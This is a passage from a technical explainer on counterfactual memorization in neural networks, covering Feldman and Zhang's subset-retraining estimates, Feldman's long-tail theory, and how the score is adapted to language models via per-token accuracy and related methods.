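1/(*pt*) + 1/((1 − *p*)*t*) + ½·e^(−*pt*/16).

The first two terms shrink as the groups of OUT and IN models grow. The last covers the unlikely event that an example ends up with far too few IN or OUT models by chance. With 4,000 networks, the last term is negligible and the other two sum to 1/1,200 + 1/2,800 ≈ 0.0012. The standard deviation of an estimate is at most the square root of this sum, about 0.035. With 2,000 networks, it is at most about 0.049. For the ten networks of the toy case, the bound is 0.94, which is too large to be useful.

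The bound does not depend on the size of the dataset, so getting a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 480 networks whether there are 50,000 examples or a million.

The true error is smaller than these figures. The proof uses half of the networks to estimate the IN accuracy and the other half to estimate the OUT accuracy, whereas Feldman and Zhang's program uses every network for both. The proof also rounds the variance up. Applying the usual formula for proportions to all 4,000 networks gives a worst-case error of about 0.017, and an error of about 0.006 for an example that IN models nearly always get right and OUT models get right 5% of the time.

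Multiplying the training times that Feldman and Zhang report by their numbers of epochs and networks gives the approximate cost:

| Dataset | Networks | IN / OUT models per example | Bound on standard deviation | One run | All runs, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 2,800 / 1,200 | 0.035 | 3.5 minutes | 10 days |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 2,800 / 1,200 | 0.035 | 4 hours | 1.8 years |
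| ImageNet | 2,000 | 1,400 / 600 | 0.049 | 50 hours on eight chips | 11 years on eight chips |

Estimating counterfactual memorization still takes hundreds to thousands of full training runs, according to *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The runs are independent, so a laboratory with hundreds of chips can finish them in days or weeks, but few groups can devote that much compute to scoring one dataset.

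Feldman and Zhang have therefore published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Other researchers use substitutes that take less compute. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes one called cumulative sample loss, which is an example's average loss over all the epochs of a single run. It uses no OUT models, so it measures how hard an example is to fit, as a forgetting count does, and can replace the counterfactual memorization score only to the extent that the two are correlated.

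### Influence on other examples

The same subtraction works for an example other than the one removed. The influence of a training example (*x*, *y*) on a test example (*x*′, *y*′) is

Pr[*h*(*x*′) = *y*′], with *h* trained on *S* − Pr[*h*(*x*′) = *y*′], with *h* trained on *S* without (*x*, *y*).

Suppose 80% of the networks that trained on the hairless training cat correctly classify a hairless cat in the test set, compared with 30% of the networks that didn't. The training cat's influence on the test cat is then 0.5. Influence can plausibly be negative too, since a dog labelled "cat" may lead networks to misclassify a similar dog in the test set. When the two examples are the same, the formula gives the memorization score, which is why Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish self-influence from cross-influence.

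Some researchers measure influence as a change in loss instead of accuracy. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of these methods, treats Feldman and Zhang's version as the special case where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Estimating influence requires no further training. Running the 4,000 CIFAR-100 networks on the 10,000 test images as well gives an estimate for each of the 500 million pairs of training and test examples. With so many estimates, some will be large by chance, and selecting the largest favors these. Feldman and Zhang therefore keep a pair only if both examples have the same label, the training example's own memorization score is at least 0.25, and the influence is at least 0.15, several times the error of a typical estimate. Removing examples one at a time works poorly for this purpose. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot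 had earlier tried it on MNIST and found no training example with a clear influence on a particular test example, although the subset method later found some.

### What subsampling changes

As one trains more networks, the estimator converges to the example's average score within random datasets made up of that example and *m* − 1 others, instead of Feldman's original score on the full dataset. For CIFAR-100, the estimate therefore describes memorization when training on 35,000 photographs rather than all 50,000.

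The difference matters most for examples that have a few close relatives. Suppose that the invented cat class contained two hairless cats, and that a network classified both correctly if it had trained on at least one of them. Removing either cat from the full dataset would change nothing, because the other would remain, so both would score 0. With random 70% subsets, about 30% of the OUT models for one cat would also lack the other, so the OUT accuracy would be 0.7 and the score 0.3, which is above Feldman and Zhang's cut-off of 0.25. With three hairless cats, the score would be about 0.09. The subsampled score is arguably more informative here, since networks do depend on having seen a hairless cat, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing one example from the full dataset.

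Memorization scores are also generally higher when the training set is smaller. Feldman and Zhang's ResNet-50 networks average 72.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-100 when trained on 70% of the data, compared with about 76% when trained on all of it. If both sets of networks fit their training data almost perfectly, the average score is about 0.28 with 70% of the data and about 0.24 with all of it.

A larger subset would bring the estimate closer to the original score but leave fewer OUT models. With 99% of the data, only about 40 of 4,000 networks would be OUT models for each example. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a rough compromise. They describe their estimates as "essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences", but checking this directly for a whole dataset would take the millions of training runs that the method avoids.

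They also justify their measure by showing that, with subsets of half the data, it is closely related to the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. A member's marginal contribution to a group is the amount the group gains when the member joins, and the Shapley value averages this over groups of every size. Here the members are training examples and the winnings are the accuracy of the network trained on them.

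The relation to the Shapley value is looser than Feldman and Zhang's remark suggests. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) compares the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, another average from game theory. The Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight, so subsets of ten examples count as much in total as subsets of 25,000. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, whatever their size. Since almost all subsets of 50,000 examples contain close to 25,000, it is in effect the average over subsets of half the data that Feldman and Zhang describe.

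Suppose a dataset has three examples, any one of which is enough for a correct answer. Each example then contributes 1 when added to the empty group and 0 when added to any other. The other two examples form four groups: the empty group, two groups of one, and the pair. The Banzhaf value weights each group by 1/4 and gives 0.25. The Shapley value weights the three group sizes equally and gives 0.33. Leaving one example out of the full dataset gives 0.

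The Banzhaf value also has a practical advantage over the Shapley value. Wang and Jia prove that no way of drawing subsets makes the Shapley value a plain difference between IN and OUT averages, so it can't be estimated that way by reusing every network for every example. They also valued 20 CIFAR-10 images by their effect on test accuracy, in five runs with different seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leaving one image out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. These values measure effects on overall test accuracy, not memorization, but they show that training noise can completely hide the effect of one example when there is too little averaging.

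According to the survey of influence methods, measures that cover several subset sizes can detect effects that a single size misses. For instance, small subsets sometimes make it easier to find examples that an attacker has planted in the data.

### Shortcuts that avoid full retraining

One family of methods does no retraining. An influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, uses the finished network's weights and the slope and curvature of its loss to calculate how the weights would shift if one training example counted slightly less. The calculation assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and that training has reached its minimum, but deep networks generally violate both assumptions. According to the survey, the result is also closer to further training from the finished weights than to retraining from scratch without the example, which the memorization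 score requires.

Feldman and Zhang tried a different shortcut, retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50. This layer is a linear classifier that turns the representation, a list of numbers the earlier layers compute from the photograph, into a score for each label. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, stored its representation of every photograph, and trained 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets of these representations. This was 720 times faster than full retraining. It also seemed reasonable, because the last layer alone has more than 200,000 weights and could in principle memorize many labels.

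The method found almost no memorized examples. Only 38 training examples had a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining, where they made up more than a third of the training set. The method found 457 pairs of training and test examples with an influence above 0.15, but in most of these pairs the two photographs do not look alike.

Feldman and Zhang conclude that most of the memorization happens before the last layer. By the end of training, the earlier layers give a memorized photograph a representation close to those of other photographs with the same label, so a new last layer classifies it correctly without having trained on it. In the invented example, the dog labelled "cat" would have a representation close to those of the cats.

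The test accuracies also support this. Retraining only the last layer on 70% of the data gave 75.8% accuracy, close to the 75.9% of the network trained on all of it, while retraining the full network on 70% gave only 72.3%. The earlier layers had already learned from the 30% of photographs withheld from each last layer, so the shortcut never produced true OUT models.

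## Which examples get high memorization scores, and why would a model need to memorize them?

Photographs with memorization scores near 0 tend to be typical of their class. Feldman and Zhang describe those with scores near 1 as atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. They show examples of both from classes such as "bobsled" in ImageNet and "bee" in CIFAR-100. They also show photographs with scores near 0.5 but don't characterize them. Since networks fit nearly all their training examples, a score near 0.5 usually means that the OUT models classify the photograph correctly about half the time.

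High scores are common outside MNIST, whose digits vary little. About 32% of ImageNet's training photographs score 0.3 or more. This is strange on the traditional view of learning, because fitting a wrong label doesn't improve a network's accuracy on new photographs, so a well-tuned training procedure should not fit such labels. Feldman's long-tail theory offers a reason why a procedure that aims for the best accuracy would fit them anyway.

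### Rare kinds and worthless outliers

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones, called the long tail, together make up a sizeable share of the data. The subpopulations that matter to a network may not be ones a person would name.

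A dataset drawn from such a mixture contains only one example of some kinds. Feldman calls these examples singletons, and the invented hairless cat is one. A network that has never trained on a hairless cat will probably misclassify one, but fitting that single photograph should help it do better on other hairless cats.

The benefit of fitting the label of a dataset's only hairless cat depends on how common hairless cats are. If one photograph in 50,000 shows one, learning to recognize them lowers the network's error by up to 0.002 percentage points, and thousands of such gains add up. Suppose the dataset also contains one picture of a cat reflected in a spoon, a kind that turns up once in billions. Fitting its label lowers the error by almost nothing. Both kinds appear once in the dataset, so a procedure that relies on counts can't distinguish the useful one and has to fit both labels or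 neither.

Feldman gives an extreme case with *n* training examples. Half of all photographs come from kinds with a frequency of 1/*n*, and the other half from kinds with a frequency of 1/*n*². For *n* = 50,000, that means 25,000 useful kinds and 1.25 billion worthless ones. A training set of 50,000 then contains about 9,200 singletons from useful kinds and about 25,000 from worthless ones, so only about 27% of the singletons are worth fitting. But a network that fits none of them has to guess on 18% of new photographs, which it could otherwise have classified correctly. A learner that knew the frequency of every kind could skip the worthless ones with almost no loss of accuracy.

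The same reasoning covers some wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any other label, fitting it gives the best chance of being correct, but a procedure that always fits such labels will fit some wrong ones too. The theory gives no reason to fit the wrong label on the dog labelled "cat", because the dataset contains plenty of other dogs from which a network could work out the right label. Feldman notes that fitting such labels can be harmful, yet networks often do it. Feldman's explanation is that benchmark datasets have few wrong labels, mostly on unusual examples, so researchers end up with training procedures that memorize aggressively.

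### The cost of not fitting singletons

Feldman proves the argument for a stripped-down problem. There are *N* kinds, each a single point with one correct label, and no notion of resemblance connects them. A random draw from a list of possible frequencies decides how common each kind is. For every learning procedure,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons it gets wrong,

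where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n*−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a kind and E is the average over the random draw. The chance of seeing a kind exactly once in *n* examples is proportional to α(1 − α)^(*n*−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds that turn up once. Getting a singleton wrong raises the error on new examples, on average, by the share of them that belong to its kind. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

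In Feldman's numerical example, the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i* (a Zipf distribution). With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. A network that guesses among ten equally likely labels is wrong 90% of the time, so not fitting the singletons adds about 7 percentage points of error (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9). The best possible learner has an error of about 15%, all of it on kinds missing from the training set.

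With two classes instead of ten, the added error falls to 4 points, on top of a best possible error of 8.5%, because a guess is more likely to be right. Consistent with this, *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports an experiment in which the average memorization score and the share of examples scoring above 0.25 both rise with the number of classes, including on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

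Whether memorization is worthwhile depends on how much of the data comes from kinds with frequencies around 1/*n*, so a long tail is not enough by itself. If every rare kind is far rarer than 1/*n*, τ₁ will be negligible even if the dataset is full of singletons.

Wrong labels reduce the extra error from not fitting singletons, but don't eliminate it. Feldman's version of the theorem for noisy labels multiplies the extra error for each singleton by a margin, the probability that its label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. If 20% of the correct labels are replaced with random ones, the margin for singletons is still at least 0.8.

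The inequality is about fitting, but a procedure must memorize a label to fit it if the other examples don't predict it. Any limit on memorization therefore reduces accuracy. Feldman calculates how much error a limit of 0.5 on every score adds, with ten classes and 5,000 kinds of example. With 50,000 training examples, the best possible error is 1.8% and the limit adds about 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the best possible error is 11.3% and the limit adds about 3.5 points. If a dataset combines two groups of these sizes, the same limit raises error more than twice as much for the smaller group.

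### What the proof assumes

In Feldman's numerical examples, the label of one kind provides no information about the label of another. In real classes, different kinds often share features. A hairless cat still has a cat's ears, so some models trained without it (OUT models) will classify it correctly, and there is less to memorize.

Extending the argument from points to photographs requires another assumption. No two photographs are identical, so fitting one exactly doesn't help on new photographs unless the answer carries over to others of its kind. One could alter any classifier to give wrong answers on only its training photographs without changing its test accuracy. Feldman rules this out with a coupling condition, which compares a training photograph whose kind appears ℓ times in the training set with a random new photograph of the same kind. The probabilities of each answer on the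 two photographs may differ by at most 1 − λ_ℓ in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event). Each singleton that the network gets wrong then adds at least λ₁τ₁ to the expected error, instead of τ₁. If λ₁ is 1, the answer carries over completely, and if it is 0, the guarantee disappears.

Feldman shows that the condition holds for nearest-neighbour classifiers when the kinds of example are well separated, and for certain linear classifiers when the data have very many dimensions and the kinds are nearly unrelated. The argument for deep networks is only an analogy, since their last layers behave somewhat like both types of classifier.

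The assumption most open to challenge is that useful and worthless singletons look alike to the learner. It holds in a model that treats an example only as a point with a frequency, but a photograph carries more information. Li and colleagues propose treating rare classes, atypical examples within a class, and errors as three distinct levels of the long tail. They also describe a proposal by Carlini and colleagues for distinguishing valid rare examples from outliers. Different models should agree more often on valid rare examples, and small adversarial changes to the image should reduce accuracy less. If such signals work well, a learning procedure could memorize selectively, and much of the case for fitting worthless examples would no longer hold.

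### Testing the theory on images

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory indirectly, because nobody knows the true kinds of photograph in ImageNet or how common each is. The theory's simplest consequence is that networks should do worse without the memorized examples. Removing the 32% of ImageNet training photographs with memorization scores of 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6.

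The difference is modest, and it would also arise if hard examples were more informative than easy ones, whether or not they were rare. Toneva and colleagues' removal experiments showed that networks can do without many easy examples. But the removed set includes mislabelled photographs. Removing those should help, so the valid examples in the set may matter more than the figure indicates.

More specifically, a useful singleton should improve accuracy on test photographs of its own kind and hardly affect accuracy on others. To look for such cases, Feldman and Zhang counted the pairs of training and test examples that passed their thresholds for memorization and influence.

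| Dataset | Pairs | Distinct test images in the pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

On both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly nine in ten of the affected test images depend strongly on just one training example, as expected if many of the useful training examples are singletons.

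They then trained 100 networks on all of CIFAR-100 and another 100 without the training examples in these pairs, which number at most 1,015, or 2% of the training set. Removing these examples lowered average test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images that the influence estimates had picked out, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. This is the best evidence for the theory, although using the same 888 images to choose the pairs and to measure the loss makes a concentrated drop more likely.

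Pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together in one series, and CIFAR-100 has many of them. Memorizing a photograph helps a lot when the test set contains nearly the same photograph, but it would help less with freshly collected images. More than 80% of the influences are below 0.4, and in most of those pairs the two photographs look alike without coming from the same series. The removal experiment includes the near-duplicates, so part of the 2.54 points comes from them.

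Most memorized examples do not appear in any pair. Of the 18,099 in CIFAR-100 with scores above 0.25, at most 1,015 have a detectable influence on a test image. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that many memorized examples are useless. The test set is also small, so a kind of image with a frequency of one in 50,000 has on average only 0.2 members among the 10,000 test photographs. The experiment doesn't show whether the other 17,000 examples are useful, useless, or influential in ways too small or diffuse to measure.

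The removal experiment also does not show whether memorization is necessary. Removing a photograph takes away everything a network could learn from it, whereas the theorem concerns a network that trains on the photograph and still gets its label wrong. Feldman and Zhang did not test whether another procedure could reach the same accuracy while memorizing less, or whether a procedure could tell useful singletons from worthless ones.

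### Networks that memorize less

Training with differential privacy comes closer to testing whether models need to memorize. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that no single example changes the outcome of training by much, so it limits memorization while keeping every example in the dataset. Feldman cites networks that Papernot and colleagues trained this way, which reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The same networks trained without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Other researchers found that private training and model compression both hurt performance most on atypical examples, as the theory implies. But private training also adds random noise to the weight updates, so limited memorization may not explain the whole gap. Feldman expects better techniques to close some of it.

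Arpit and colleagues concluded in 2017 that learning doesn't require memorization. They used regularization, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely, to make networks worse at fitting random labels, and accuracy on real data hardly suffered. Feldman replies that almost all of these networks still fitted the real training labels nearly perfectly while their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they must still have memorized many of those labels. Only two of the techniques left training accuracy noticeably short of perfect, at about 97%, and with those two, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels. Feldman's reply seems right, since a network can lose some capacity to memorize random labels and keep enough for the real ones.

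### Tests on language

Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal experiment on text in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*. They fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, whether one sentence follows from another, and which topic a question belongs to. On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Removing the most memorized 30% of the film-review sentences lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%.

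On average, 36% of the phrases in the most memorized tenth of the negative sentences are positive, compared with 23% in all negative sentences and 15% in the least memorized tenth. The most memorized sentences mix praise with criticism, which makes them hard to classify even if they are not especially rare. The evidence from the second task fits the long-tail explanation better. One highly memorized example requires the model to connect "keyboard" with "piano", a pairing that occurs only twice in the training data.

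This is weaker support than the image experiments provide. Zheng and Jiang computed their scores with an influence function instead of retraining models. They also did not look for test sentences that depend on particular training sentences, so they tested only the prediction about overall accuracy.

*Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023) scored five million sentence pairs, a million for each of five target languages, using 40 translation models trained on random halves of the data. A pair's score is the difference between the probability that models trained on the pair (IN) and models not trained on it (OUT) give to the reference translation. Translations containing rare words tend to score higher, with a Spearman correlation of −0.46 between the score and the frequency of the rarest word. Training on high-scoring pairs also mattered most for the quality of the models,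 though such pairs also affect how often the models hallucinate.

The translation models failed to learn much of the noisiest data in 100 epochs. This limits how far Feldman's theory applies, since his argument suggests that models will fit worthless outliers along with the useful examples. When the German side of a pair was a sentence about something else, even models trained on the pair gave that sentence a low probability, so the pair's memorization score was low too. Pairs with subtler faults, such as a French translation that leaves out a name, scored higher.

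### When memorized examples do not help

In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample from medical imaging. They trained networks to detect prostate tumours in infrared images and in ordinary photographs of stained tissue from the same samples. To estimate memorization, they removed the hardest 5% of the training images, ranked by a combination of forgetting counts and several other difficulty scores, and measured how much worse networks trained without them did on those images. Removing the hard images left test accuracy roughly unchanged for the stained-tissue networks, which memorized more, and raised it by 2.36 points for the infrared networks, which memorized less.

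Oh and colleagues conclude that the infrared networks rely on misleading patterns spread across many images, and that removing hard images disrupts those patterns. The evidence is suggestive at best, because difficulty is only a proxy for memorization and the confidence interval on the infrared networks' test accuracy is ±5 points. Still, removing the hard examples did not do the damage that Feldman and Zhang found on ImageNet for either kind of image.

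*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes how memorization can do harm. A network may learn a spurious correlation, a cue that goes with the label in the training data but not in general. If it also memorizes the exceptions, its training loss reaches zero early and no longer drives it to learn a better pattern. The paper notes that memorization can be beneficial or even essential on other data. Feldman's model has no spurious cues, so it cannot represent this harm.

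### Combining memorized examples

In Feldman's theory, fitting a singleton improves accuracy only on new examples of the same kind. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that it can also help when a model combines several rare features it has memorized. They prove this for a linear model whose inputs each contain a few features, some common and some very rare. If the labels contain no noise, the smallest weights that fit the training data are correct for nearly every feature that appears, including many that appear once. The model therefore predicts accurately on combinations of rare features that never occurred together in training.

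The researchers then trained neural networks to predict the sum of the labels of three images. Most of the images were MNIST digits, but ten came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and each of these appeared only once in training. Every test input contained two of the ten, in combinations absent from the training data. A network that processed the three images separately and added up the results had a test loss of 0.18, but its test loss was 2.87 when it was trained with a strong penalty on large weights, which kept it from fitting the training data as closely. A network that mixed the three images together from its first layer had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, so memorization helped only when the network's design allowed it to reuse what it had memorized.

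The test inputs contain the same ten Omniglot images that the networks trained on, so the experiment shows that a network can recombine memorized items. It provides little evidence about whether the network would recognize a new drawing of the same character, which is the benefit that Feldman's theory requires. Zhou and colleagues also note that memorization can hurt composition when the rare features have wrong labels or spurious correlations. A network that has memorized one wrong label will make errors in every combination that includes it.

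## How is the score applied to language models?

Feldman's definition compares how often different networks give an example its correct label, but the text that a language model trains on has no labels. The model instead learns to predict each token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. At every position in a document, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the loss depends on the probability it gives to the token that comes next. A document of 500 tokens therefore supplies about 500 classification problems, each with tens of thousands of possible answers.

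Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues adapted Feldman's score to language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They measure performance by per-token accuracy. At each position in a document, the model predicts the most probable next token given the true text so far, and its accuracy is the share of these predictions that match the document. The score is again the IN accuracy minus the OUT accuracy, so if IN models predict 60% of the tokens correctly and OUT models 35%, it is 0.25.

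### Why reproducing a text is weak evidence

A simpler and more common test gives the model the beginning of a training document, called the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the words that follow, called the suffix. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, explain what goes wrong with it. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The murder was committed by John Doe". A model may well produce "John Doe" after that opening without remembering the document, because John Doe is a common placeholder name. Bayes' rule separates the possibilities:

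P(suffix | prefix) = P(suffix) × P(prefix | suffix) / P(prefix).

The left side can be large because the suffix is common everywhere or because it goes with this prefix in particular. Only the second reason suggests that the model memorized the document.

Templates cause the same problem on a larger scale. Collections of web text contain thousands of pages that differ only in a name and a few numbers, so a model can reproduce most of one page after training on the others.

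*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing whether a model can reproduce a text amounts to computing the counterfactual score on the assumption that OUT models, those trained without the text, would always fail. This assumption is reasonable for a long and complicated string, which a model is very unlikely to produce by luck. For short or simple strings, the test doesn't separate memorization from how easy the string is to predict.

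### Four hundred models per dataset

Zhang and colleagues scored the first 2²¹ documents (about 2.1 million) from each of three collections: RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and the English part of Wiki40B (Wikipedia articles). For each collection, they trained 400 models with about 112 million weights, each on a random 25% of the documents. Each document therefore has about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models. They define the score over random subsets, so the models give an estimate of the defined score rather than of a leave-one-out score on the full dataset.

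Each model trained for 60 epochs. Developers of large language models usually make about one pass over the data, but Zhang and colleagues wanted their models to fit these much smaller training sets well enough for memorization to show. Validation accuracy started to fall at around epoch 5, so the models spent most of their training overfitting. The average per-token accuracies were:

| Collection | Training documents | Validation documents | Difference |
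|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 44.21% | 27.90% | 16.31 points |
| RealNews | 47.59% | 31.09% | 16.50 points |
| Wiki40B (English) | 66.35% | 49.55% | 16.80 points |

The average score equals the generalization gap, as it does for images, so it should be about 0.16 or 0.17 in all three collections if the validation documents resemble the training documents. The individual scores on RealNews fit this: only 0.5% of documents never scored above 0.1 during training, while 85% never scored above 0.2. The models therefore memorized nearly every document slightly, but few strongly. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, more than a third of the photographs score above 0.25. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure itself. A photograph has one label, which a network either needs to memorize or doesn't, whereas a document's score averages over hundreds of tokens, many of which are easy for any model or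 hard for every model.

These RealNews documents show the range:

| Score | Document |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | A report on job discrimination against Jewish applicants, entirely in capital letters |
| 0.58 | A page that mixes English and Arabic |
| 0.58 | A recipe for pork soup with wonton noodles |
| 0.28 | A report on a Texas student whose school withdrew a suspension |
| 0.04 | An article on new stock options for Digital Realty Trust |
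| 0.04 | Almost the same article, about Abercrombie & Fitch |

Text in an unusual form, such as capitals, tables, lists or foreign languages, scores highest. Reports of particular events come next, and templated text scores lowest. Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern when they group documents by website. The United Nations Digital Library, which has many multilingual documents, scores high, as does a television listings site. A commentary site that often quotes other news outlets scores low, presumably because its text appears elsewhere in the collection.

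Zhang and colleagues wanted the score to pick out rare information, such as the details of one event, and to filter out general knowledge. It does filter out the templates, but a layout found in only one document raises the score as effectively as a fact found in only one document. A researcher looking for memorized facts would therefore first have to set aside many examples that score high because of odd formatting.

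### Memorization and simplicity

To show how the score relates to difficulty, Zhang and colleagues plotted each document's score against what they call its simplicity, which is the IN accuracy plus the OUT accuracy. A document is simple if models predict it well whether or not they trained on it. Three invented documents illustrate the calculation:

| Document | IN accuracy | OUT accuracy | Simplicity | Score |
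|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Unusual news report | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Page from a template | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.91 | 0.03 |

The real documents follow this pattern. The simplest have low scores, those of intermediate simplicity have the highest, and scores fall again for the hardest documents because even the IN models could not learn them well. Many of the hardest documents are badly formatted or contain foreign languages. In Wiki40B, which has cleaner text, the hardest documents are less hard than those in the other two collections.

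This shape arises partly because each accuracy must lie between 0 and 1, so the score can't exceed either the simplicity or 2 minus the simplicity. A document with a simplicity of 0.13 has a score of at most 0.13, and only a document with a simplicity of exactly 1 could reach a score of 1. The possible values form a triangle with its tip in the middle, so a peak there is not surprising. Zhang and colleagues also replaced each accuracy *a* with its logit, log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which has no upper or lower limit. The triangle disappeared, but the ranking of documents changed little, with Spearman correlations between the two versions of 0.90 to 0.95.

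The low scores of the hardest documents matter more than the peak. These language models leave much of their training text unlearned even after 60 epochs, whereas the image networks fitted nearly all their training examples. Dankers and colleagues' translation models similarly failed to learn the noisiest sentence pairs. A low score can therefore mean either that the model would have predicted the document without training on it or that the model never learned it. The IN accuracy distinguishes the two cases.

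### How near-duplicates lower the score

Zhang and colleagues searched RealNews for near-duplicates, which they defined as pairs of documents with a normalized edit similarity above 0.7. Roughly, changing fewer than 30% of the tokens turns one document into the other. About 38,000 of the 2.01 million documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39, so documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores.

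The subset design explains why, as it did for the class with two hairless cats. When a model's random 25% subset leaves out a document, it still has a 25% chance of including a given copy. If either one is enough to learn the text, the document's score is 75% of what it would have been without the copy. With *k* other copies, the score is multiplied by 0.75 to the power *k*, which is 24% for five copies and 6% for ten. Each copy lowers the score less here than with the 70% subsets used for images, because smaller subsets are more likely to leave the copy out too.

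Zhang and colleagues compared C4 with a version from which other researchers had removed about 3% of the documents as near-duplicates, and found no significant difference between the distributions of scores. The removal criterion was conservative, and the cleaned version still contained many placeholder pages that differed only in the names of a person and a school. These pages had scores of about 0.02 to 0.04. Documents with high scores were mostly unaffected, as expected, since they had few copies to remove.

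### Whether memorized documents help with other documents

The 400 models also provide estimates of one document's influence on another, which allow a test of the long-tail theory on text. For most RealNews validation documents, no single training document has a noticeable influence.

When influence is large, the two documents are usually the same story. The highest-influence pair that Zhang and colleagues show, at 0.38, is a Reuters article that appears in both sets, once under an "http" address and once under "https". A pair at 0.12 is two websites' copies of an Associated Press story about a book by Pope Benedict XVI, and a pair at 0.07 is two accounts of the same hockey game. Below 0.02, Zhang and colleagues could see no relation between the documents.

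Documents with memorization scores above 0.4 tend to have less influence than those with somewhat lower scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these are low-quality text, which a model can learn only by memorizing and which doesn't help it predict other documents. As with the images, a useful document may also show little influence because the small validation sets contained nothing related to it. These results support the long-tail theory less strongly than the CIFAR-100 experiments did. Memorizing a document helps when much of its text turns up again, but the experiment shows little benefit beyond that. Zhang and colleagues expect that more capable models might show influence between documents that share meaning but not wording.

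### Scaling up the subset method

The experiment took 1,200 training runs, using models and datasets that Zhang and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude smaller than those of commercial language models. It is impractical to train hundreds of copies of a frontier model to score its training data.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used this approach on a much larger scale for membership inference, which means guessing whether a model trained on a given text. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. For each setting they used 128 models, each trained on a random half of a pool of C4 documents, and the largest pool contained 100 million documents. Their method compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of IN models and OUT models on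 the same text, so it depends on the same difference as the counterfactual score.

The differences were small. Hayes and colleagues measure success by the probability that a randomly chosen training text looks more like a training text than a randomly chosen unseen one does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they trained each model for one pass over an amount of data suited to its size, success stayed below 0.7 for every size and was 0.553 for the largest model. When they trained a model with 140 million weights for ten passes over the same documents, success rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

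They did not publish counterfactual scores for individual texts, so the comparison with Zhang and colleagues is indirect. But the result suggests that IN and OUT losses overlap heavily for most texts after one pass, and that scores from models trained for 60 epochs overstate how much an ordinary language model depends on a single document. Zhang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since overall memorization in their models grew steadily with the number of epochs.

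### Estimates from a single training run

Lesci and colleagues avoid retraining by using difference-in-differences, a method from economics. It can estimate the effect of a new law, for example, by comparing the change in a region that adopted the law with the change over the same period in a region that did not. For a language model, the treatment is one training step on a particular batch of text, and the comparison group is text that the model never trains on.

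Let *g* be the step at which the model trains on a batch, and *c* a later checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the model. Let *Y* be the average log-likelihood of a group of texts, which is higher when the model predicts them better. The estimated memorization of the batch at checkpoint *c* is

[*Y* at *c* − *Y* at *g* − 1, on the batch] − [*Y* at *c* − *Y* at *g* − 1, on the held-out text].

Suppose the batch's average log-likelihood rises from −300 to −280 over this period, while the held-out text's rises from −310 to −298. The batch gained 20, but it would presumably have gained about 12 even if the model hadn't trained on it, because the model was improving at predicting text in general. The remaining 8 is the estimated effect of training on the batch. Subtracting the starting values also means the held-out text need not be exactly as difficult as the batch.

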